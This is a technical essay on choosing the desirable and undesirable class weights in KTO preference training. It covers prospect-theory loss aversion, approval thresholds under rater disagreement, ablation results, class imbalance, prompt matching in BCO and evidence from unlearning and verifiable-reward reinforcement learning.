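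KTO's curve is smooth because λ_D multiplies the value of a desirable response on both sides of the reference point. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 2, a desirable response at the reference point has a value of 1. Moving it up by 10 nats adds 0.46, and moving it down by the same amount subtracts 0.46. With λ_D = 1, both changes are half as large. On Tversky and Kahneman's median curve, by contrast, a gain of 10 has a value of 7.6 and a loss of 10 has a value of −17.1.

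*Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) compares several definitions of loss aversion used by economists. Köbberling and Wakker define it as the slope just below the reference point divided by the slope just above it. For KTO this ratio is 1, whatever the weights. Wakker and Tversky require the curve to be steeper at every loss than at the gain of the same size. DPO's curve, log σ, meets this requirement, but KTO's does not because it is equally steep at both.

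The class weights can still create a different asymmetry. If λ_U is 2 and λ_D is 1, an undesirable example has twice the gradient weight of a desirable one at the same distance from the reference point. The default weights are both 1, which removes this asymmetry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, even though it gives these same defaults.

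Ethayarajh and colleagues answer the objection that their weights aren't prospect theory's λ. They expect training to eventually put every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. The label would then match the side of the reference point, so λ_U would apply only to relative losses and λ_D only to gains.

This happens late in training, however. Every example starts at the reference point, where its gradient weight is highest, and once the two classes are far apart, neither λ_D nor λ_U has much effect. Some examples can never be sorted, because raters disagree about the response and the dataset contains it under both labels. Even in perfectly sorted data, λ_U can match λ in size but works in the opposite direction, because the value of an undesirable response rises as its implied reward falls, while the value a person assigns to a loss falls as the loss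 grows.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest a version closer to prospect theory, which they leave to future work. It would give a desirable response a higher λ_D below the reference point than above it. With β = 0.1 and λ_D set to 2 below and 1 above, the gradient weight would be 0.05 just below the reference point and 0.025 just above. This would restore the kink at the reference point and increase the gradient weight on good responses that training had wrongly made less likely. It would also double the weight on bad responses mislabelled as good, since those tend to end up below the reference point too.

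### How loss-averse people are

Making KTO copy human loss aversion would require knowing how strong that aversion is. Economists still use Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 in simulations of financial markets, although it is based on students' hypothetical choices.

In the largest review, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The famous estimate of 2.25 is outside this range, and in their 2021 working paper Brown and colleagues say it "seems a bit too high". A few very large estimates pull the mean up, and the median of the reported coefficients was 1.69. About 94% of the coefficients were above 1, the level at which gains and losses count equally.

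The working paper summarises two earlier meta-analyses that gave lower figures. One covered consumers' choices between brands and estimated the coefficient at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. The other, by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, fitted the same formula to the raw data from 17 articles about gambles and got 1.31.

The result depends a good deal on which gambles the experimenters offer. If every gamble has a positive average payoff, participants can't show that they would accept a worse one, so the study can't detect people who care more about gains than losses. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that a 2025 re-analysis of Brown and colleagues' data by Yechiam and Zeif found a coefficient of only 1.07 for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications,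 records a similar result from 2022. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with the original method, but the loss aversion disappeared for small amounts in five studies with symmetric gains and losses in random order.

Loss aversion also depends on who is choosing. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12, which loses a dollar on average. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists predicted the students' answers almost exactly but expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

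A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this, because only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing, worth $7.50 on average, to a certain $5.90. Chapman and colleagues also used longer series of choices to estimate a coefficient for each person. The coefficient was below 1 for 47% to 57% of people in the representative samples and 16% to 32% in the student samples.

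An average loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 now looks too high, even for the mostly student and laboratory samples in the literature, and the coefficient may be below 1 for roughly half of Americans. Anyone setting λ_U from psychology would have to choose between quite different estimates, all of which concern gains and losses of money.

### How much approval a response needs

Weights of 2 and 1 train almost the same model as weights of 1 and 0.5, because AdamW and similar optimisers cancel out scaling applied to both class weights. Their absolute size can still matter if the trainer clips gradients or adds a second term to the objective. Otherwise, it is mainly the ratio of the weights that matters, and this ratio has a simple interpretation when people disagree about a response.

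Suppose many people rate the same answer to the same prompt, and a share q of them call it desirable. As before, let u = β(r − z_0). The training loss is λ_D(1 − σ(u)) for each approving label and λ_U · σ(u) for each disapproving one, so the average is

q · λ_D · (1 − σ(u)) + (1 − q) · λ_U · σ(u) = q · λ_D − [q · λ_D − (1 − q) · λ_U] · σ(u).

The average is a straight line in σ(u). If the square bracket is positive, raising the response's probability always reduces the training loss, and if it is negative, lowering the probability does. The bracket is positive when

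q > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

With equal weights, KTO raises the probability of any response that more than half of its raters approve of and lowers the probability of the rest. This threshold falls to one third if λ_D is twice λ_U, and rises to two thirds if λ_U is twice λ_D. Setting λ_U/λ_D to a human loss-aversion coefficient would put the threshold at 69% for a coefficient of 2.25, 66% for 1.955 and 52% for 1.07.

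KTO has no intermediate target on either side of the threshold. With equal weights, it pushes a response with 51% approval in the same direction as one with 90%, though a fortieth as hard, and both pushes fade only as the response saturates. This property also makes KTO resistant to random label errors.

A cross-entropy objective treats disagreement differently. It replaces the two training losses with −λ_D · log σ(u) and −λ_U · log(1 − σ(u)), which is the form BCO uses, though with a different reference point. The average is now lowest at a definite place. Setting its derivative to zero gives

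q · λ_D · (1 − σ(u)) = (1 − q) · λ_U · σ(u),

and therefore

u = log[q / (1 − q)] + log[λ_D / λ_U].

The first term is the log-odds of approval, and the weights only add a constant to it. Doubling λ_D moves the target by log 2 (0.69), which is 6.9 nats of implied reward when β is 0.1. The table compares the two objectives at that β.

| Share who approve | λ_D : λ_U | KTO | Cross-entropy target, relative to the reference point |
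|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 : 1 | Down until it saturates | −4.1 nats |
| 40% | 2 : 1 | Up until it saturates | +2.9 nats |
| 60% | 1 : 1 | Up until it saturates | +4.1 nats |
| 60% | 1 : 2 | Down until it saturates | −2.9 nats |
| 90% | 1 : 1 | Up until it saturates | +22.0 nats |
| 90% | 1 : 2 | Up until it saturates | +15.0 nats |

The two objectives always put a response on the same side of the reference point. But cross-entropy makes only a modest change when the majority is modest, and a small change in the weights produces a small change in the target. In KTO, a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training for a contested response without changing it for a popular one.

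This derivation treats each response separately. In a real model, all responses share parameters and their probabilities must add up to one, so training on other examples can push a response's probability in the opposite direction from the one its own labels favor.

### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about disagreement among raters when the two weights are equal. A prompt has two possible responses, y_a and y_b. A majority p of raters prefers y_a, and the rest prefer y_b. The trainer splits each preference into a desirable and an undesirable example, so y_a is labelled desirable with frequency p and y_b with frequency 1 − p. Since p is above one half, KTO raises the probability of y_a and lowers that of y_b, and its optimal policy always gives y_a.

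DPO's optimum is a compromise. Its training loss for the prompt is lowest when β(r(y_a) − r(y_b)) equals log[p/(1 − p)], which means that

π(y_a) / π(y_b) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y_a) / π_ref(y_b).

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the size of the majority. If the reference model favoured y_b, the minority's choice, by more than this factor, the trained policy still favours it. The table gives the factor and its logarithm in nats.

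| Majority for y_a | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 (2.0 nats) | 1.5 (0.4 nats) |
| 60% | 58 (4.1 nats) | 2.3 (0.8 nats) |
| 75% | 59,049 (11.0 nats) | 9 (2.2 nats) |

Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a worst case, for a small majority and a badly aligned reference model. But a reference model's probabilities for two whole responses often differ by more than a factor of 58. Suppose every token has a probability of one half, the minority's answer has 200 tokens and the majority's has 210. The reference model then gives the minority's answer 1,024 times the probability of the majority's, purely because it is shorter. With a 60% majority and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy reduces this ratio to about 18 to 1, so it still nearly always gives the minority's answer.

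(In their informal summary of the theorem, Ethayarajh and colleagues say that y_b has the higher implied reward in this situation. By their own proof, y_a does. Its probability has risen relative to that of y_b, but not by enough to overtake it.)

A defender of DPO can answer that the method is meant to work this way. DPO inherits RLHF's deliberate penalty for drifting from the reference model, and β sets how large it is. Anyone who wants the majority to count for more can lower β, as the table shows. DPO's optimum also depends on the size of the majority, since a 75% majority moves the odds much further than a 55% majority, while KTO's optimum is the same for both.

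The theorem also holds only under narrow conditions. It assumes only two responses, a policy that can assign them any probabilities, and training that continues to the optimum. In practice, saturation slows KTO down long before the model gives the same answer every time. The proof also treats the reference point as fixed, as KTO's gradient does. Most importantly, it assumes equal weights. With a 60–40 split and λ_D twice λ_U, both responses exceed the threshold of one third, so training pushes both up, at the expense of any other responses the model could give. With λ_U twice λ_D, neither reaches the threshold of two thirds, so training pushes both down. Loss-averse weights would therefore penalize any answer that divides opinion, including the one most people prefer.

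Whether a model should follow the majority depends on why people disagree. If 40% of raters marked the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem as correct, the model should ignore them. If 40% prefer a brief reply and 60% a detailed one, a model that always gives a detailed reply is worse for the 40% than one that sometimes gives a brief one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that taking the majority's choice conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as those in the tradition of John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. The people in common feedback datasets also don't represent the wider population, so the majority in the data may be a minority outside it. And since users' tastes adapt to the models they use, a widely deployed model of this kind could make those tastes more alike. However, thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are cheap enough to collect from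 groups that these datasets usually leave out, and developers could use them to train different models for different users.

### Changing λ_D

The ablation experiments varied λ_D from 0.5 to 2.0 with λ_U fixed at 1. The training data had equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The second column gives the approval threshold that follows from each pair of weights.

| λ_D | Approval threshold | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
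|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 43% | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 33% | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

If λ_U/λ_D is read as the human loss-aversion coefficient, the first setting, λ_D = 0.5, is almost exactly as loss-averse as the average person in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis. It had by far the worst score on BBH, nearly 16 points below the model before training. Equal weights did best on BBH, GSM8K and MMLU. On GSM8K, the score fell from 53.5 with equal weights to 43.0 at λ_D = 2, a drop of 21 questions out of 200, which is probably too large to be due to chance. The drop to 47.0 at λ_D = 0.5 is 13 questions and could more easily be due to chance.

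Based on their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend an effective ratio of λ_D to λ_U between 1 and 1.5, after adjusting for any difference in the number of desirable and undesirable examples. They conclude that sensitivity to gains works better than sensitivity to losses, the reverse of human loss aversion. They attribute this to the scoring of most benchmarks, which rewards good answers more than it penalizes bad ones. On GSM8K, for example, an absurd answer and a near miss both score zero.

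The sweep gives this conclusion only partial support. Of the weights 0.75 and 1.33, one favours undesirable examples by 4 to 3 and the other favours desirable examples by the same ratio. The two scored the same on GSM8K, but favouring undesirable examples was 5.2 points better on BBH and 2.5 points worse on HumanEval. At 2 to 1, favouring desirable examples was 14.8 points better on BBH but 4 points worse on GSM8K. The sweep is better evidence against a strong tilt in either direction than for a tilt towards desirable examples. The recommended range also rests on other datasets. On UltraFeedback, the source of these scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues found a ratio of 1 to 1 best.

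The approval threshold may explain these scores. Good and bad responses share many features, such as grammar, layout and stock phrases. When half the examples are desirable, a feature that is equally common in both kinds has an approval share of one half. With equal weights, the upward and downward pushes on it roughly cancel. With λ_D = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, so training makes the shared features less likely, and these could include the answer format that BBH scoring requires. With λ_D = 2 training makes them more likely, somewhat as supervised fine-tuning on both good and bad responses would. The scores are consistent with this explanation but are not enough to confirm it.

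Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a version of KTO that saves memory by omitting the reference model, and chose λ_D = 1.75 for it. Changing λ_D to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points, so this version is more sensitive to the weight and harder to tune than standard KTO.

### When bad outputs matter more

Benchmarks that only count right answers are a poor guide to applications where one terrible output outweighs many good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the opposite setting, with more total weight on undesirable examples than on desirable ones, may work better for preventing toxic text, but they don't test this.

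*GuardPaint* (2026), a safety method for text-to-image models, tried heavy weights of this kind. It adapted KTO with a weight of 1 for safe images, 5 for nudity and 12 for violence. For text, weights like these would mean that training made a contested response more likely only if more than 83% (for a weight of 5) or 92% (for a weight of 12) of its labels were favourable. The developers later replaced KTO with BCO because of failures in training. Those failures are weak evidence about the weights, partly because the printed formula has the wrong sign for safe images, so minimising it would move the model away from the safe target.

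*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a more general case for emphasising bad examples. Cheng argues that what people like depends on context and on many qualities at once, so no finite set of examples can specify it. Errors, however, are separate and can be checked, as when a response contradicts itself. Prohibitions also accumulate, because a ban on inventing citations stays valid when someone adds a ban on revealing private data. Each one permanently rules out some responses, until almost all that remain are acceptable. Cheng compares this to chess grandmasters, who usually win by not losing. The paper also cites experiments in which penalising wrong reasoning, without rewarding correct reasoning, matched PPO on mathematics.

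Cheng applies the argument to KTO, reasoning that an "undesirable" label decisively excludes a region of possible responses, while a "desirable" label only weakly indicates a single point. Loss-averse weighting would then be right because undesirable labels carry more information. But KTO's default weighting isn't loss-averse, so its success doesn't support the argument. The closest thing to a test is the λ_D = 0.5 setting, which did badly on BBH. Cheng's paper has no experiments.

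The claim about information also depends on how common good responses are. If exactly one of 100 candidate answers to a maths problem is right, a "desirable" label on that answer identifies it, while an "undesirable" label on another leaves 99 candidates. If 99 of 100 possible replies to a greeting are fine and one is insulting, an "undesirable" label on the insulting reply shows that all the others are fine. Cheng's examples of prohibitions also specify the fault, whereas a thumbs-down doesn't. A user may have disliked one false sentence in a long, otherwise good answer, and KTO will lower the probability of the whole answer.

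Cheng accepts that this approach may not suit helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep learning those from positive preferences while using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. Cheng's position on safety agrees with Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice about toxicity, but the two disagree on factual accuracy and reasoning, where the only available scores support roughly equal weights.

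## Choosing the weights when desirable or undesirable examples are rare

The sweep over λ_D used equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Logs of user feedback may be unbalanced, in which case the class weights also have to correct for the difference in counts. KTO averages its training loss over all the examples together, so a class with ten times as many examples initially has ten times as much influence on the policy.

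The effective ratio measures the balance between the two classes:

effective ratio = (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U),

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping it between 1 and 3/2. For a dataset with 1 desirable example to every 10 undesirable ones, they would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15.

Suppose there are 1,000 desirable examples and 10,000 undesirable ones, and β is 0.1. Every example starts with a gradient weight of λβ/4. With both class weights at 1, the gradient weights total 25 for the desirable class and 250 for the undesirable class, an effective ratio of 0.1. Setting λ_D to 10 raises the desirable total to 250, and setting it to 15 raises it to 375. If the counts were reversed, λ_D would stay at 1 and λ_U would be between 6.7 and 10, because the recommended range keeps the desirable total at 1 to 1.5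 times the undesirable total whichever class is rare.

Leaving the imbalance uncorrected is risky, because an effective ratio of 0.5 gave poor results on BBH in the λ_D sweep, and 0.1 is much lower.

When several people rate the same response, the correction also lowers the approval rate above which KTO raises that response's probability. With λ_D at 10 and λ_U at 1, this threshold falls from one half to 1/11, so KTO raises the probability of an answer with two thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down. That makes sense if users rarely click thumbs-up, since 20% approval is then better than average, but less sense if the answers really were bad. The rule assumes that the imbalance comes from how the data was collected, and whoever sets the weights should check whether it does.

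### Where the recommended ratios come from

The published figures differ a little.

| Figure | Effective ratio | λ_D for 1 desirable to 10 undesirable, with λ_U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General recommendation of Ethayarajh and colleagues | 1 to 3/2 | 10 to 15 |
| Their best result on imbalanced samples of three mixed feedback datasets | 4:3 | 13.3 |
| Their best result on imbalanced samples of UltraFeedback | 1:1 | 10 |
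| Hugging Face's recommendation | 1:1 to 4:3 | 10 to 13.3 |

A 4:3 ratio worked best on the three mixed datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, OpenAssistant and SHP), whichever class was smaller. Hugging Face gives no source for its range, but its ends are the two ratios that Ethayarajh and colleagues found best. They call their wider range empirical, though they report no score at exactly 3/2. When the classes are as unbalanced as 1 to 10, correcting the imbalance matters much more than which of these figures is used.

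A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to reason better about factual questions. A reasoning trace counted as desirable if the model answered correctly with reasoning switched on and wrongly with it switched off, and as undesirable in the opposite case. This gave 4,830 desirable examples and 2,143 undesirable ones. Their method is KTO, except that some steps in a trace count for more than others in the implied reward. They kept λ_D at 1 and varied λ_U. The table adds the effective ratio, calculated from their counts.

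| λ_U | Effective ratio | NQ-Open accuracy | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 34.1% | 67.1% |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 36.3% | 69.6% |
| 1.2 | 1.88 | 36.5% | 70.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 37.3% | 70.7% |
| 2.0 | 1.13 | 31.7% | 67.4% |
| 2.2 | 1.02 | 32.0% | 68.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 32.1% | 67.1% |

The best setting was at the top of the recommended range. But two other settings in the range, 1.13 and 1.02, did worse than making no correction, and on NQ-Open they did worse than no training. NQ-Open has 3,610 test questions, so a drop of 5.6 points is about 200 questions, which is too large to be due to the choice of questions. It could still be due to variation between training runs, since there is only one score per setting. The scores also fall abruptly between 1.5 and 2.0 and then stay level, which looks more like a training failure than a gradual effect of too much weight on bad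 examples. Wang and colleagues think that undesirable examples suppress behaviour more strongly in their method than in ordinary KTO.

On UltraFeedback, by contrast, an effective ratio of 1 gave better BBH results than 1.33. No single ratio is reliable in every setting, and testing two or three takes little effort compared with collecting the labels.

### Throwing examples away

The figure of 13.33 for λ_D comes from an experiment testing whether KTO benefited from training on data derived from preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues had made their KTO data by splitting such pairs, so they randomly discarded a growing share of the desirable examples, kept all the undesirable ones, and trained Llama-7B on what remained. After removing 90% of the desirable examples, they set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, for an effective ratio of 4:3. The removal left most undesirable responses without their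 preferred counterparts and shrank the dataset by 45%, but KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs, but weaker evidence about rare examples. DPO was a weak baseline for a model of this size, because preference training had added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Random discarding is also the mildest way to make a class rare, because the remaining 10% covered the same sorts of prompts and good answers as the original set, which real thumbs-up labels might not.

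Jindal and colleagues ran a more direct test with ELBO-KTO, their version of KTO for diffusion language models. They removed either desirable or undesirable examples from a public dataset of about 13,500 labelled responses, and each time set the weights so that λ_D · n_D equalled λ_U · n_U. The win rate against the original model fell when they removed examples of either kind, but much more when they removed desirable ones.

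They connect this with the earlier finding that KTO works better when it is more sensitive to gains than to losses. But that finding was about how much weight to give each class, whereas here the total weights stayed equal and the number of different examples changed. A likely explanation is that a good answer shows the model what to write, while a bad one leaves open what to write instead. Losing a good example would then do more harm than losing a bad one, and giving the remaining good examples more weight would not make up for it.

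The two experiments' results are compatible. KTO could still beat DPO with few desirable examples in one experiment, and ELBO-KTO did better with more desirable examples in the other.

### What a larger weight cannot do

Giving an example a weight of 10 has roughly the same effect as including it ten times. This can restore a rare class's total influence on training, but it doesn't add variety. If a feedback log has only five approved poems and four of them rhyme, extra weight makes the policy more likely to write rhyming poems.

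Heavy weights also make the policy fit each rare example more closely. With λ_D at 10 and β at 0.1, a desirable response has to rise about 36 nats above the reference point before its gradient weight drops to that of an undesirable response at the reference point. With λ_D at 1, its weight would fall below that level as soon as it rose above the reference point.

The gradients become noisier too. In a random batch of 32 from a dataset with a ratio of 1 to 10, the average number of desirable examples is 2.9. About one batch in five contains one or none. Each of these examples counts for ten, so the desirable side of the update swings widely from batch to batch while the undesirable side barely changes. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives a sense of the cost:

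(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 1,000 examples with a weight of 10 and 10,000 with a weight of 1, the effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is 20,000² / 110,000, or about 3,600. If individual gradients are equally variable, the weighted average over all 11,000 examples is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 3,600.

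A larger batch helps because it is more likely to include desirable examples. At a ratio of 1 desirable example to 10 undesirable ones, a batch of 128 contains 11.6 desirable examples on average, and a batch with none is extremely unlikely. Jindal and colleagues used batches of 8, and nearly half of such batches would have no desirable examples at that ratio. They also prove upper bounds on the variance that random masking adds to their gradient. These bounds grow with the square of the larger class weight, though part of that growth only reflects the larger scale of the training loss.

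By default, Hugging Face's trainer shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds 1, so batches with several heavily weighted examples may lose some of their extra influence. Setting λ_D to 1 and λ_U to 0.1 gives the same effective ratio as 10 and 1 and makes this less likely. The trainer also reads the data in its stored order, because it pairs each prompt with a neighbouring response to estimate z_0. A file that lists all the approved responses first therefore needs shuffling before training.

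Nor does an effective ratio of 1 stay at 1. It describes the start of training, when every example has its peak weight, and afterwards the two classes can saturate at different speeds. Write s(u) for σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z_0). The balance at any later moment is

(λ_D · sum of s(u) over desirable examples) / (λ_U · sum of s(u) over undesirable examples).

Suppose the ratio starts at 1, β is 0.1, and training moves the desirable responses 30 nats above the reference point and the undesirable ones 10 nats below it. The desirable examples then have 18% of their peak weight and the undesirable ones 79%, so the ratio falls to 0.23. If the distances were swapped, the ratio would rise to 4.4.

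It is hard to predict which class will saturate first. A few heavily weighted examples are easy to fit, so the rare class tends to saturate sooner. But z_0 can't be negative, which makes undesirable responses saturate sooner. Ethayarajh and colleagues keep the weights fixed throughout training, so nothing corrects the imbalance that develops when one class saturates before the other.

Imbalance causes a further problem in ELBO-KTO because its reference point is the average implied reward of the batch. Suppose a batch has one desirable response at 30 nats and seven undesirable ones at −30. The average is −22.5, so the desirable response is 52.5 nats above the reference point and gets 2% of its peak weight, while the undesirable ones are 7.5 nats below it and get 87%. Even with λ_D at 7, the desirable response has almost no influence on the update. With four of each at the same rewards, all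 eight would get 18% of their peak weight. A rare undesirable response loses influence in the same way, so this can't explain why losing desirable examples hurt more. It may, however, have made both kinds of imbalance look worse than they would be in ordinary KTO.

### When good and bad answers come from different prompts

Jung and colleagues describe an assistant that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up labels come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down labels mostly from coding prompts. A policy trained on these labels can lower its loss by making everything that looks like code less likely, including good code. Raising λ_D doesn't help much because it mainly adds weight to the writing examples.

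Besides shifting the reference point, BCO gives each undesirable example a weight that depends on its prompt x:

w(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x),

where p⁺(x) is how common such a prompt is among the thumbs-up examples and p⁻(x) is how common it is among the thumbs-down examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each label. The thumbs-up set has 800 writing prompts and 200 coding prompts, and the thumbs-down set has 200 and 800. The weight is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a thumbs-down on writing and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a thumbs-down on coding. The weighted thumbs-down totals become 800 for writing and 200 for coding, the same as for thumbs-up, so being code no longer counts against a response.

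Real prompts don't fall into two distinct kinds, so Jung and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. A small text-embedding model with 137 million parameters turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression uses them to predict whether the prompt belongs to the thumbs-up set. The weight is the predicted probability of thumbs-up divided by that of thumbs-down. Averaging eight such regressions, trained on different parts of the data, raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1.6 points compared with using just one.

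The derivation assumes equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. When the numbers differ, Bayes' rule adds a factor:

p⁺(x) / p⁻(x) = [p(up | x) / p(down | x)] · (n_U / n_D).

With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down examples, a classifier trained on all of them gives odds that are a tenth of the correct ratio. Whether to multiply the odds by 10 depends on how the trainer averages. BCO's formula averages each class separately, so it needs the factor of 10, or the undesirable class will have too little weight. KTO averages over all the examples together, so the uncorrected odds are right. If the 10,000 thumbs-down examples have 2,000 writing prompts and 8,000 coding prompts, the odds are 0.4 and 0.025, and the weighted totals are again 800 and 200. In KTO, these weights can therefore match the prompts and bring the effective ratio to 1 at the same time.

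To test the matching, Jung and colleagues built datasets from two parts of UltraFeedback, ShareGPT and FLAN. The ShareGPT prompts come from chatbot conversations that users had shared, and FLAN is a collection of language tasks written as instructions. Some prompts had both a good and a bad response. The remaining ShareGPT prompts had only good responses, and the remaining FLAN prompts had only bad ones. The researchers varied the share of prompts with both responses, trained StableLM-2 1.6B on each mixture, and tested it on 300 prompts of each kind.

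When only a quarter of the data came from two-sided prompts, KTO and BCO without matching both did worse than the starting model on FLAN prompts, the kind that mostly had bad answers in training. One would expect this failure from the coding example. Matching prevented it in BCO, which did better than the starting model.

Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback by counting a response as thumbs-up only if it had the top helpfulness score. Matching improved the results for both models on all three datasets. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of them. It is unclear how much of this was due to the prompts, because there were also unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, and they list no class weights for KTO.

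Matching the thumbs-down examples to the thumbs-up prompts cuts the weight of complaints about coding to a quarter, although coding is what the assistant most needs to improve. If a kind of prompt never gets a thumbs-up, complaints about that kind get a weight near zero. The alternative is to reweight the thumbs-up examples to match the thumbs-down prompts, which in the example would multiply the weight of each approved piece of code by 4. Jung and colleagues tried this as well, and it gave their best result on one dataset but did worse than no matching on another. They also tried giving the most weight to prompts whose labels were hardest to predict with the classifier, and this beat KTO and the unmatched version. Some form of matching seems worthwhile, but the best form isn't settled.

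### Training on one kind of example

With only desirable examples, KTO comes close to supervised fine-tuning, especially when β is small, and λ_D has almost no effect because AdamW cancels it. With β = 0.1, KTO had a higher average score than supervised fine-tuning on the same data, but only because of its mathematics score. On the other five tests, KTO averaged 34.8 and supervised fine-tuning averaged 35.5. Someone with only desirable examples might as well use supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't need a reference model.

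Training on undesirable examples alone is riskier because every update lowers the probability of some response, and the data doesn't determine which responses should become more likely instead. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully on rejected responses alone and advises a conservative learning rate.

The closest evidence comes from unlearning, where researchers try to make a model forget private or copyrighted text. A common objective is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which minimises −(2/β) · log σ(−β · r) for each unwanted response. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that this penalty becomes small once the policy makes the response less likely than the reference model does. KTO's push on undesirable responses fades in a similar way. With β = 0.1, an unwanted response whose log-probability has fallen 50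 nats below the reference model's keeps about 1.3% of its initial gradient weight under NPO and 2.7% under KTO with z_0 at zero. If this fading were enough to protect the rest of the model, NPO should protect it at least as well as KTO does.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) applied negative preference optimisation (NPO) to a model on the unlearning benchmark TOFU, and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They blame penalising whole responses, because most words in an unwanted answer are ordinary ones that good answers also need. When they used ChatGPT to mark the sensitive words and penalised only those, the model still lost 74% of its usefulness. Adding a term that trained the model to keep producing the ordinary words slowed the decline considerably.

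That extra term serves the same purpose as desirable examples in KTO, which keep up the probability of the grammar and vocabulary that good and bad answers share while the undesirable examples push it down. Even a few hundred good responses are therefore worth adding to a dataset of bad ones. If users supply none, ordinary answers from the reference model could be used once someone has checked them.

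### Evidence from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses single responses, each with one of two labels. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the basic version, in which the model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and every token gets a reward of +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO then normalise the rewards so that they average zero in each batch.

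This normalisation amounts to an effective ratio of 1. If a share p of the answers is right, the average reward is 2p − 1. Subtracting it leaves 2(1 − p) for each right answer and −2p for each wrong one. Multiplying these values by each class's share gives 2p(1 − p) and −2p(1 − p), which are equal in size. When one answer in 11 is right, it gets 1.82 and each wrong answer gets −0.18, a ratio of 10 to 1, as in KTO's standard case. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it balances the classes within each prompt and avoids the mismatch that BCO tries to repair.

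Some researchers have since studied the two kinds of feedback separately. In the experiments that Cheng cites, penalties alone worked far better than they did in unlearning. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that right answers sharpen correct reasoning patterns the model already has, that wrong answers encourage it to explore, and that training needs both. Its method adjusts the weights of the two kinds for each token during training, which made training more stable and improved the results. All its experiments were on text-based reasoning.

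The success of penalties alone probably doesn't carry over to KTO, mainly because its responses come from a different source. In reinforcement learning, responses are sampled from the current policy, so a wrong answer is one the model is likely to write now. Penalising it moves probability to other answers that are already fairly likely, some of them correct. Once the model stops giving a wrong answer, it stops being penalised for it. KTO usually trains on a fixed dataset, often written by other models. It can keep lowering the probability of responses that the policy would never produce, limited only by saturation, without improving the answers that the policy does give.

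The labels differ as well. A program that checks arithmetic makes few mistakes, whereas a thumbs-down may reflect a false statement, a rude tone or a slow connection. The finding that the two kinds of example contribute different things is more likely to hold for KTO than any particular ratio between them, and it agrees with what happened when Jindal and colleagues removed some of the examples from either class. The best ratio has to come from tests on KTO itself.

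### Setting the weights

1. Count the desirable and undesirable examples, overall and for each main kind of prompt. Find out whether the imbalance reflects the quality of the answers or only who bothered to click.
2. Give the rarer class a weight of 1 and the commoner class a weight equal to the smaller count divided by the larger. For 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, this means λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 0.1.
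3. If the two labels come from different kinds of prompt, use per-prompt weights like BCO's, or balance the labels within each kind.
4. Shuffle the data and use a batch large enough to contain several examples of the rarer class, up to about 128.
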